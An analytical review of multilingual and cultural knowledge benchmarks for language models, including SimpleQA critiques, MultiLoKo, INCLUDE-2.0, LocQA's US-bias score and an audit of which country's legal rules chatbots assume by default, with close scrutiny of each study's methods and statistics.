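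The gap is too large to dismiss, even with a rough comparison figure. However, it shows which languages people used but not where they lived. Someone in Lagos or Mumbai may write to a chatbot in English and expect an answer that fits Nigeria or India. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that in WildChat, another collection of chatbot logs, 53.7% of the queries were in English but only 21.6% of the internet addresses were in the United States.

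The audit of the Arena also counted conversations from 2023 rather than votes, so it can't show how today's voters affect the ranking. To find out, researchers would need to know where voters live and compare, for example, a ranking based on Kenyan votes with the overall one.

### A rubric and a test written to fit it

*Whose Facts Count?* makes the broader claim that SimpleQA's design favours one kind of knowledge. Zahra and colleagues support this with a rubric based on culturally responsive evaluation, an approach concerned with whose knowledge and values an evaluation represents. The rubric has six parts, each worth 0 to 2 points, and a higher total means a larger cultural "deficit". A program scored all 4,326 questions, and two people separately scored 52 of them to check how consistently raters could apply the rubric.

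| What raises the deficit | Mean score in SimpleQA | Agreement between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Question assumes a Western setting | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Evidence is mainly or only in English | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Question demands a single answer | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Individuals get the credit for what groups did | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Global South is absent or seen through a colonial lens | 0.08 | −0.40 |
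| Oral or community knowledge can't supply the answer | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two values are negative, so the raters agreed less often on those parts than chance would predict, even after discussing their differences.

The program's scores also have problems. SimpleQA requires a single answer to every question, but the program gave 76% of the questions zero points for that requirement. It gave all 600 Arena prompts 1 point for relying on English evidence, including the 142 that were not in English, so that part of the score looks more like a fixed assumption than a measurement.

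Zahra and colleagues then wrote a 50-item counter-benchmark on subjects such as oral traditions, community knowledge and non-Western science. Its mean deficit was 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. The difference is about one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 1.01), which researchers usually call a large effect.

The row on English evidence accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14 points between the means, because every SimpleQA question scored 1 there and every item in the counter-benchmark scored 0. Without that row, the means would be 0.78 for SimpleQA and 0.64 for the counter-benchmark. The standard deviations would stay the same, since scores in that row don't vary within either test, and d would fall to about 0.12. With only 50 items, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

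The same team designed the rubric and wrote the counter-benchmark's items, so the counter-benchmark is not independent evidence that SimpleQA is culturally narrow. Its low score mainly shows that people who know the rubric can write questions that satisfy it. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that a test from another team would be more convincing. They also ran no models on their 50 items, so the comparison can't show whether a model that does well on SimpleQA would do badly on other kinds of knowledge. The counts of Colombian questions and English prompts don't depend on the rubric and are much stronger evidence.

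### Does arithmetic depend on a place?

In *Culture is Everywhere*, a position paper with no new experiments, Oh and colleagues object to testing culture with a few trivia questions while treating all other tasks as universal. They would call a task cultural if doing it well depends on cultural context, knowledge, norms or what users expect. Even writing an email can be cultural by this definition. A Korean employee writing to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which a marker who expects an American email may see as padding.

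They also argue that metrics with one correct answer penalise valid differences between cultures. They think an LLM judge may not help, because it can introduce the same dominant perspective.

This argument is hard to apply to arithmetic. The product of 20 and 1.1 is 22 in every country, even where people write 1.1 as 1,1. The Global MMLU reviewers found that hardly any science and mathematics questions depended on a culture or region.

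Word problems can require knowledge as well as calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese model, includes a DROP prompt about how many points the Dolphins, an American football team, lost by. If the passage gives the final score, the reader only has to subtract. But if a passage says that a kicker made three field goals and the question is how many points they were worth, the reader has to know that a field goal in American football is worth three points. Dua and colleagues, who created DROP, acknowledge that some of their questions need a little knowledge of sport. The answer to the field-goal question is nine wherever the reader lives, because the passage makes clear which sport it describes.

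The answer to other word problems depends on the country. Suppose a shirt's marked price is 20, sales tax is 10%, and the question asks what the customer pays. In most American shops the marked price excludes tax, so the customer pays 22. In Britain and the European Union, prices shown to consumers normally include tax, so the customer pays 20. A model can do the multiplication correctly and still lose the mark because it assumed the wrong country.

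Oh and colleagues are right that a task can look universal and still contain a local assumption, but the price tag example doesn't show that arithmetic itself is cultural. Test makers can check for such an assumption by moving the question to another country and seeing whether the gold answer still holds. Changing the tag to "20 before tax" fixes this question, because the customer then pays 22 everywhere.

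## Tests made from local sources: MultiLoKo and INCLUDE-2.0

Moving a question to another country can expose a wrong gold answer, but only questions written from local material add anything about that country to the test. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) consists of short-answer questions about Wikipedia topics that are well known in one place and little known elsewhere. INCLUDE-2.0 consists of multiple-choice questions, mostly from local exams. The questions in both were also translated, to compare local tests with translated ones and see how much the language of a question matters.

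### Writing questions from local Wikipedia pages

Hupkes and Bogoychev, two researchers at Meta, collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including English. For each language, they started with the 6,000 Wikipedia pages that people visited most between 2016 and 2021, and took passages of about 3,000 characters from them. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (most local) to 5 (least local). A small town's radio station would get a 1, a politician known only in one country a 3, and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo a 5. The researchers dropped every topic rated above 3.

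Native speakers then wrote questions about the remaining passages. Each question had to depend on more than one sentence of the passage and have one short answer that would not change over time. A different group of annotators reviewed the questions, and two more people tried to answer each one. The researchers discarded a question if either of these two people thought the stored answer was wrong or found the question ambiguous.

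Finally, human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions in those languages into English. Google Translate produced a second set of translations. The Swedish part therefore has questions about topics local to Sweden, in both Swedish and English, and questions about topics local to English-speaking countries, translated into Swedish.

Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024, and marked the answers by exact match. These are the results for the best three:

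| Model | Average score on local questions | Gap between best and worst language | Largest difference between local and translated questions in any language | Average gain from asking in the local language instead of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 points | 21 points | 6.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 points | 17 points | 6.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 points | 22 points | 3.1 points |

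Some of the low scores come from the marking rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because it wrote out its reasoning when the instructions asked for just a name or a number, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of the comparisons between languages. The basic version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7%, while the version trained for chat scored 2.5%.

### Local questions compared with translated ones

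A developer who tested GPT-4o only on translated English questions would have misjudged its score in one language by 22 points. The local questions were harder than the translated ones in some languages and easier in others.

Each of these scores is based on 250 questions, because the researchers kept half of the benchmark private. A score of 34% therefore has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. Differences of up to about 8 points in a single language could be due to chance, but a 20-point difference is very unlikely to be.

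The choice of questions also changed which languages looked difficult. Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by average score, once on the local questions and once on the translated ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 (1 would mean the same order). For Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, it was 0.54. If a team at Google had used translated questions to decide which languages needed more work, it might well have picked the wrong ones.

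It's harder to say why the scores differ, because the local questions cover different topics in each language and have different writers. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages, ahead of French and Spanish, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions. So a high score on local questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows the place well.

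The models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. Score differences between the two kinds of question in individual languages largely cancelled out, so the average difference for each of the three leading models was less than one point. Every model scored lower on Google's machine translations than on the human ones, by 0.4 to 5.8 points on average, but the order of the models barely changed.

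Asking the same local question in two languages gives a cleaner comparison because the topic stays fixed. Most models did better when the question was in the language of the place it concerned, even though they generally handle English best. Of the questions Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both. A model may therefore have learned a fact about Sweden from Swedish text but be unable to recall it in English.

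South Asian languages showed the opposite pattern. Bengali ranked 26th easiest on the original questions but 4th on the same questions in English, and Hindi moved from 14th to 5th. The models had apparently learned many of the facts but had trouble with the languages.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) includes MultiLoKo results for newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses only the questions originally written in English, so its results can't show whether these models are more accurate about other places.

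MultiLoKo also groups its questions by language rather than by country. The Spanish questions may concern Spain, Mexico or Peru, and Hupkes and Bogoychev did not control the mix. Someone choosing a model for use in Peru can't get a separate score for that country.

### From INCLUDE to INCLUDE-2.0

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) had already collected questions by country. Native speakers helped gather 1,926 exams, including school and university exams, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving and boating licence tests. The full collection had 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries, with about 40% taken from existing benchmarks.

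GPT-4o scored about 77% on a sample of these questions, but did much worse on some local subjects. In Greek, for example, it scored 71.3% overall and 54.1% on medical licensing questions. The history exams allow a fairer comparison because the subject stays the same. In every language with exams on both regional and world history, except Telugu, GPT-4o did better on world history.

For most other subjects, the first INCLUDE couldn't separate local knowledge from difficulty. It labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so every question in an Armenian history exam counted as cultural, regardless of its content. The label also depended on the subject. Mathematics and chemistry counted as region-agnostic, and they were among GPT-4o's lowest-scoring subjects.

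Every question in INCLUDE-2.0 has an English translation and a label for one of the four kinds described earlier (region-agnostic, region-conditional, region-anchored and region-embedded). It is also broader, with over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The languages include 32 African languages and 14 from India. Romanou and colleagues drew on existing public benchmarks for widely used languages, but about 78% of the material is new.

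Questions in the same language can now be separated by country, with Spanish questions from 20 countries and Arabic questions from eight. The country matters even when choosing which language to ask in. Across the models tested, average accuracy on local questions from mainland China was 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English, while for questions from Hong Kong it was 1.2 points lower in Chinese. The Hong Kong figure is based on only 263 questions.

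The coverage is very uneven, with 24,102 questions in Persian but 130 in Slovak, and 15,027 on law but only 133 on geography. Romanou and colleagues calculated a score for each language and averaged those scores, giving each language equal weight so that Persian wouldn't dominate the results. They also warn against using the benchmark to compare countries or languages, because a country's score depends partly on which exams the contributors could find and how hard those exams were.

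### Results by kind of question

Romanou and colleagues tested four commercial models and 20 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The table gives the commercial models' in-language accuracy, the share of questions they answered correctly in the original language. These models were current in the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | All questions |
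|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 77.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.2% | 86.1% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

All four models did best on region-anchored questions, which concern one place but have widely documented answers, and worst on region-embedded questions, whose answers are mainly in local sources. The drop between the two averaged 14.5 points across the four models, and was 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 16.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. The open-weight models had almost the same average drop (14.4 points), but Gemma 4-31B, the best of them overall, dropped 23 points.

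Models also scored 6.6 points higher on average on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, so a question isn't hard for them just because it is about Ghana or Peru. A model trained on a lot of English text has probably seen the capital of Peru named many times, while a region-agnostic exam question may require several steps of algebra. Because the two kinds of question differ in subject and difficulty, scores on region-agnostic questions are a poor guide to how well a model should do on local ones.

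The instructions also name the country for the region-conditional scores, so the 77.7% measures how accurately Gemini 3.5 Flash answers questions about local rules when it is told which country applies. It doesn't measure which country the model assumes by default.

The comparison of region-anchored with region-embedded questions depends on the accuracy of labels assigned by GPT-5.5. To check them, two annotators labelled 100 of the questions themselves. The main text of the INCLUDE-2.0 paper reports 76% agreement between the annotators and GPT-5.5, but according to its appendix, 76% is how often the two annotators agreed with each other. GPT-5.5 matched an annotator's label 79.5% of the time on average, and 89.5% of the time when the two annotators agreed.

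These rates suggest that GPT-5.5 applied the definitions about as consistently as the annotators did. But the annotators were experts in AI, not in the places the questions covered, and they read the questions in English translation. They may not have known, for example, whether a Ghanaian festival is well documented in English.

The labelling could also be circular. If GPT-5.5 tended to call facts region-embedded because it didn't recognise them, the questions about those facts would be hard for it, and probably for similar models, because of how they were labelled. Random labelling errors would instead make the two kinds of question look more alike than they are. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they need an independent measure of how widely a fact is documented. One option would be to count how often it appears in a large collection of English web pages.

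### The same question in two languages

Every question appears in two languages, so a model can answer it correctly in both, only in the original, only in English, or in neither. The next table shows the share of each outcome for all questions that are not region-agnostic. I calculated the first and last columns from the published accuracy figures, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

| Model | Both correct | Only the original correct | Only English correct | Both wrong |
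|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 20% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 43% |

Luck accounts for some of the answers in the middle columns. A model that guesses at random among four options in both languages will be right in the original language but wrong in English 18.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.75), and right only in English equally often. Since luck adds the same amount to both columns, the difference between them is more informative than either number alone.

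All four commercial models did better in the original language than in English. Romanou and colleagues also tested each combination of model and language separately. For the commercial models, the original language had a statistically significant advantage in 208 of 355 combinations, and English in two. Most open-weight models did better in English. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 43.9% of these questions correctly in English and 32.9% in the original language.

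When a model answers a question correctly only in English, the usual cause seems to be weak skills in the other language. Of the local questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5% in the original language. The share was nearly as high, 54.2%, for region-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge. Larger open-weight models were more accurate overall, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap between English and other languages.

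The cases where a model is right only in the original language are more ambiguous. The model may recall a Turkish fact more easily in Turkish, or the English translation may have distorted the question. GPT-5.5 made all the translations, and nobody checked the full set. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Turkish grammar may make little sense in English.

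GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage on its own translations. The results show no clear sign of this. Its accuracy fell by 6.2 points from the original questions to the English ones, compared with 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Questions that most models miss in both languages

The models may lack some local facts altogether. To find these gaps, Romanou and colleagues looked for region-anchored and region-embedded questions on which a group of 23 models did no better than chance in either language. These questions, which they call "knowledge-dark", make up 13.6% of the total, but 34.2% of the 5,708 questions from Ghana and 30.0% of the 8,406 from Nigeria. Qatar and Israel have slightly higher shares, based on far fewer questions.

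The 13.6% describes the whole group, mostly open-weight models, rather than its best models. If all four commercial models answered a question correctly and the other 19 missed it, the group would score 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the question could still count as knowledge-dark.

Missing knowledge plausibly explains many of these questions, but probably not all. Models that know nothing about a subject should answer correctly about a quarter of the time. On roughly half of Ghana's knowledge-dark questions, the models did significantly worse than that, which means many of them chose the same wrong option. They may share a false belief, perhaps because they apply a better-known country's custom to Ghana. The gold answer could also be wrong.

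Translation errors are a particular concern for the Ghanaian questions, which are in Twi, Ga, Dagbani, Fante, Dangme and Ewe. Even the best model answered only 46.3% of all the Ga questions correctly. If GPT-5.5 also handles Ga poorly, its English translations may be unreliable, and a model could then fail in both languages even if it has learned the fact. It would be worth having Ga and Twi speakers check a sample of the translations and gold answers before concluding that current models lack a third of these facts.

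The questions also provide little evidence of how well the models serve Ghanaians who write in English, the country's official language. A question about Ghanaian law or schooling, written in English by a Ghanaian examiner, would test that more directly.

### Local knowledge behind weak language skills

A model can know a good deal about a place and still score badly in the local language. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens by testing 79 models on two sets of questions in 13 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Telugu.

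The general questions came from the culturally agnostic part of Global MMLU, and the cultural questions from local benchmarks, including the first INCLUDE. Native speakers confirmed that the cultural questions required local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these questions into English, and native speakers removed the poor translations.

Comparing raw scores on the two sets would be unfair if one set were harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a method from educational testing, the Rasch model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model on the same scale:

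probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages, and estimated a separate ability for each model, set of questions and language. They then calculated three gaps:

- the general gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on the general questions
- the cultural gap is the same difference on the cultural questions
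- the knowledge gap is the cultural gap minus the general gap.

For Greek and Bengali together, the average general gap was −0.95 and the average cultural gap −0.26. If a model had a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in the local language would fall to 37% on a general question but only to 54% on a cultural one. The local language still makes cultural questions harder, but not nearly as much as it does general questions. The knowledge gap of about 0.7 is the difference between these two effects.

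The general gap favoured English for every model and language in the main results. The cultural gap favoured the local language for Chinese and French, but often favoured English elsewhere. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have local knowledge that weak language skills hide. The local-language advantage was usually visible without correction in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have smaller language weaknesses.

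Results from models with extra training in one language fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested five, including Meltemi for Greek and Bielik for Polish, and all did better on cultural questions in their own language than in English. General models, on average, did about equally well in both or slightly better in English. But the Persian and Arabic models had only slightly smaller knowledge gaps than general models, so their training seems to have improved their language skills more than their access to local facts.

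The 98% figure is probably too high, because the general questions were translated from English while the cultural questions were translated into it. If translating a question lowers a model's score by 0.2 on the ability scale, the general gap will be −0.2 and the cultural gap +0.2, which produces a knowledge gap of 0.4 even if the model recalls local facts equally well in both languages. The checks by native speakers reduce this problem for the cultural questions, but the Global MMLU translations vary in quality. Models may also have seen the English MMLU questions during training, as they have been public since 2020.

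INCLUDE-2.0 offers a way around this, because its questions all started in the local language and GPT-5.5 translated them all into English. Any general cost of translation should affect every kind of question. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in the original language than in English:

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
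| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | 6.8 |

The advantage of the original language on region-anchored questions is within a point of its advantage on region-agnostic ones, so local knowledge adds almost nothing to it. On region-embedded questions, the advantage is 5 to 8 points larger than on region-agnostic ones. These results support Zhang and colleagues' claim for facts found mainly in local sources, but not for widely documented facts. Translation may account for part of the 5 to 8 points, since the name of a dish or a ritual is harder to translate than a chemistry problem.

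Either way, these commercial models are more likely to answer a question about a local custom correctly if it is asked in the local language rather than in English, as long as they handle that language well.

### Rankings in single languages

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest overall on INCLUDE-2.0, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. The difference was significant in only 8 of those 36. In Kannada, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 78.37% and Gemini 78.19%, a difference of one question out of 541.

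The order of the models was mostly the same across languages. The median correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking in a single language was 0.95. The mean was lower, at 0.86, because a few languages had very different rankings.

In the most extreme case, Oromo, the correlation was almost zero. Gemma 3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored highest with 27.0%, while Gemini scored 23.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so these results are a poor reason to choose Gemma for users in Ethiopia. In Galician, Gemini came first with only 31.7%. A strong model should read Galician without much trouble because it is so close to Portuguese. I would therefore suspect a fault in the questions or the answer key before concluding that every model lacks knowledge of Galicia.

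Thellmann and colleagues found similar stability when they compared the rankings of 29 models on translated MMLU and on parts of the first INCLUDE. Kendall's tau was 0.87 for the Lithuanian questions and 0.72 for the Estonian ones, which means that about 94% of model pairs were in the same order for Lithuanian and about 86% for Estonian. The Estonian set has only 224 questions, which may explain its lower figure.

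Strong models tend to do well on any test, so Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether the translated score helped to predict the local one after accounting for a model's size and its reading score in the language. It reliably helped for four of their seven local tests, including the Lithuanian one. The evidence was weaker for the Estonian questions and the Danish citizenship test, and the translated score did not significantly improve predictions for the questions about Swedish people and events. A translated test can therefore help a buyer make a shortlist, but it is least useful for judging the most local knowledge.

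### Choosing an answer and producing one

All the questions in INCLUDE-2.0 are multiple choice, so lucky guesses raise the scores above what the models know. If GPT-5.4-mini either knew an answer or guessed blindly, its 62.5% on region-embedded questions would mean that it knew half of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. Models can often do better than blind guessing by ruling out unlikely options, so the share it knew may be lower.

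People who ask a chatbot about a local custom don't usually supply four possible answers, as the first INCLUDE does. GPT-4o scored about 77% on that test and 34% on MultiLoKo, where it had to produce the answer itself. The format can't explain the whole difference, because the tests have different questions and MultiLoKo's exact-match marking is strict. To measure the format's effect, researchers would have to ask the same local questions with and without the options.

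*MSQA* (2026), a newer benchmark of locally written questions with short answers, shows that scores still differ widely between languages. Doubao-2.0-Pro-H, a Chinese model, scored 55.7 out of 100 on the Chinese questions and 56.1 on the Portuguese, but 30.9 on the Thai and 27.6 on the Japanese.

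## Questions that name no country: LocQA and the jurisdiction audit

INCLUDE-2.0 tests region-conditional questions with instructions that name the country, but people often leave the country out. Someone in Dublin who asks when the tax year ends expects the Irish date and may not think to mention Ireland. The model then has to choose a country, and if it chooses the wrong one, it can give the wrong date even if it has learned the Irish rule.

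### Why naming the country hides the default

When a test names the place, the model doesn't have to make this choice. The prompts in *Place Matters* (2025), for example, specify whether a legal question concerns Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Two models could both get perfect scores on these questions and still behave differently when the prompt leaves out the city. One might ask where the user lives, while the other applies Californian law to everyone.

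Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when they asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had learned the usual colour of pumpkins in Japan but didn't use it by default.

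They measured this effect in seven models, using questions with two possible answers, such as an American name and a Turkish one. One version of each question was in English and began with a statement like "I live in Turkey". The other was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and named no country. Most models did at least 10 percentage points better when the prompt named the country, and for one model the gap on the Bengali questions was 68 points. But the two versions also differ in language, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will show a large gap whatever it assumes about the user's location.

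A model can infer the place from even one local word. When Veselovsky and colleagues put the name of a local dish, currency, city or cultural object before the question, the gap shrank sharply. A test of which locale a model assumes by default must therefore leave out such clues as well as the country's name.

### How LocQA is built

In April 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues released LocQA, a benchmark designed for this purpose. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, including "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers for countries where at least a million people speak the language natively. They were told to keep the questions vague about the country. The Hebrew version, for example, uses a general word for parliament because "Knesset" would point to Israel.

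Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and German has three. Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Portuguese have two each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. LocQA has 44 gold answers for each of these 49 locales, or 2,156 in total. Some are "not applicable", since a question about the prime minister has no answer in a country without one.

LocQA's English locales are Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, Nigeria and India are missing, although English is an official language in all three, so LocQA can't measure how well a model's default suits a user in Nairobi.

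Mor-Lan and colleagues gave the questions to 32 models without any other instructions. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. An LLM judge then compared each reply with the gold answers for the locales of the question's language and with the US answer. It didn't check for answers from other countries, so LocQA can't detect when a model answers a Hindi question with British facts.

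### The US-bias score

For each language, the score is:

US bias = (share of questions for which the reply includes the US answer) − (average share of the language's locales where that answer is correct)

The subtraction accounts for the American answers a model would give by chance. If half of a language's locales have the same drinking age as the United States, a model that answers for a random locale will give the American age half the time. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated the score for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results, so that Spanish wouldn't dominate.

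The 32 models scored 0.24 on average, ranging from about 0 for Falcon 3, a small open-weight model, to 0.42 for Grok 4. Their replies included the US answer for 50% of the questions, compared with the 26% expected from the gold answers.

The score can penalise a completely correct reply, so 0.24 should not be read as an error rate. For example, the US answer to a hypothetical Spanish question might be correct in 2 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. One of the two is the United States, which LocQA includes because it has many Spanish speakers.

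| Reply to the invented question | Calculation | US bias |
|---|---|---|
| Only the US answer | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The correct answer for each of the 20 locales | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only an answer that is wrong in the United States | 0 − 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A question about where the user lives | 0 − 0.1 | −0.1 |

A model that lists every local answer correctly gets the same score as one that assumes everybody lives in the United States.

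This problem doesn't arise in a language with one locale. A reply in Japanese that gives only the correct answer for Japan scores 0 − 0 if the US answer is different, and 1 − 1 if it is the same. Four of the 11 languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese) have one locale, so their scores alone would be a better measure of unwanted American answers.

A US-bias score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives good local answers. The judge found neither a local answer nor the US one in 18.2% of replies from instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow users' requests), with a range of 5% to 51% across models. Such replies lower the score, whether the model sensibly declined to guess or went off topic. But they don't explain most of the differences between models, because the ranking stayed similar when Mor-Lan and colleagues left them out (a correlation of 0.81).

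### Which American answers are errors

The researchers sorted the replies with American content into categories. These are the three largest, apart from replies where the US answer was also the correct local one:

| Category | Share of all replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer appears alongside a correct local one | 17.5% | A Korean reply about telephone codes lists Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan |
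| Selection: the model chooses an answer that the United States shares with only some of the locales | 8.7% | A Spanish reply gives 911 as the emergency number |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A French reply about "the constitution" gives the date of the American one |

Erasure is clearly an error, and it occurred in about one reply in 15. Selection is an error only for some users. The 911 reply is right for Mexico, which has more Spanish speakers than any other country, and we can't tell from the reply whether the model was giving Mexico's emergency number or the US one.

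I wouldn't count most intrusions as errors. The Korean question was "What is my international phone code?", and the reply began with the caveat that the answer depends on the user's location. A reader in Seoul gets the right code along with two that they don't need. Without intrusions, the share of replies with a potentially harmful American answer is between 6.5% (counting only erasure) and 15.2% (counting erasure and selection).

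Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that when models add a foreign example, they consistently choose the United States. They may be right, but their count can't establish it, because the judge ignored extra answers for countries such as Japan and Britain. To test the claim, someone would need to count how often models add each country.

The results by topic also need care, because law, the category with the lowest US bias (0.05), has only three questions. Two of them are yes-or-no questions, about whether pepper spray is illegal and whether jaywalking can lead to a fine. The US answer is correct for more than half of the locales anyway. The drinking age, the driving age and parental leave come under "State and Country" rather than law, and that category had the highest US bias, at 0.30.

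### Small countries and instruction tuning

LocQA also measures which countries a model favours within a language:

regional score = (a locale's share of the matches in the model's replies) ÷ (its expected share from the gold answers)

A score above 1 means a locale's answers appear more often than expected. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below it. In French, France was over-represented, and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were under-represented.

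A locale's average score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of people who speak the language there. This relationship explained 41% of the variation between locales. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, scored low despite having tens of millions of French speakers. The amount of text published online about each country might predict the scores better than the number of speakers does.

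Favouring a large country is sometimes reasonable. If a model must give one answer and the only clue to the user's location is that the question is in Spanish, it will be right most often by answering for the country where the most Spanish questions come from. But users in Honduras will get the wrong answer whenever their rule differs from that country's.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions, trained only to continue text. They put three simple questions with answers, such as 2 + 2, before each test question to help the base models answer in the right format. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias. Its regional scores were usually closer to 1.

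The paper calls the increase in US bias a "cultural alignment tax". However, instruction tuning also led the models to give more answers per question, and this increase correlated strongly with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). As the invented Spanish example shows, longer lists raise the score even if they are correct. The experiment is good evidence that instruction tuning makes models list more possibilities, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more likely to assume the user is American.

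### The jurisdiction audit

Chatbots that assume the wrong country's rules are most likely to harm people asking about taxes, benefits or employment law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a Canadian business magazine's report on accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. To find out which country's rules models use by default, they wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Tax filing and payment procedures".

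Each prompt had an English and a Mandarin version. Wang and Suresh gave both to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). They also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They ran each prompt with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with a requirement to give a single best answer. An annotator sorted the 2,520 replies (60 × 2 × 7 × 3) by the country whose rules each reply mainly used.

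The table combines the published results for the American and Chinese models:

| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | One other country or region | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
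| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The language of the prompt strongly affected which country's rules the models applied. All seven models used US rules more often in English and Chinese rules more often in Chinese, under all three system prompts. Even the Chinese models mostly chose US rules when they had to give a single answer in English.

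When the prompt demanded a single answer, 74.5% of English replies used US rules. Without that demand, about a quarter did, and asking for a concise answer made little difference to that share. The 74.5% figure is therefore a good measure of which country's rules the models default to when they have to choose, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get US rules.

About half of the replies in Chinese used China's rules, even without any pressure to choose a country. A Mandarin speaker living in Canada may therefore be more likely to get the wrong country's rules when asking in Mandarin than in English.

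One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 replies without knowing which model had written them. A second person relabelled 150 and agreed on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. Disagreement on one label in six could affect small differences between models or system prompts, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 74.5% and 2.4%.

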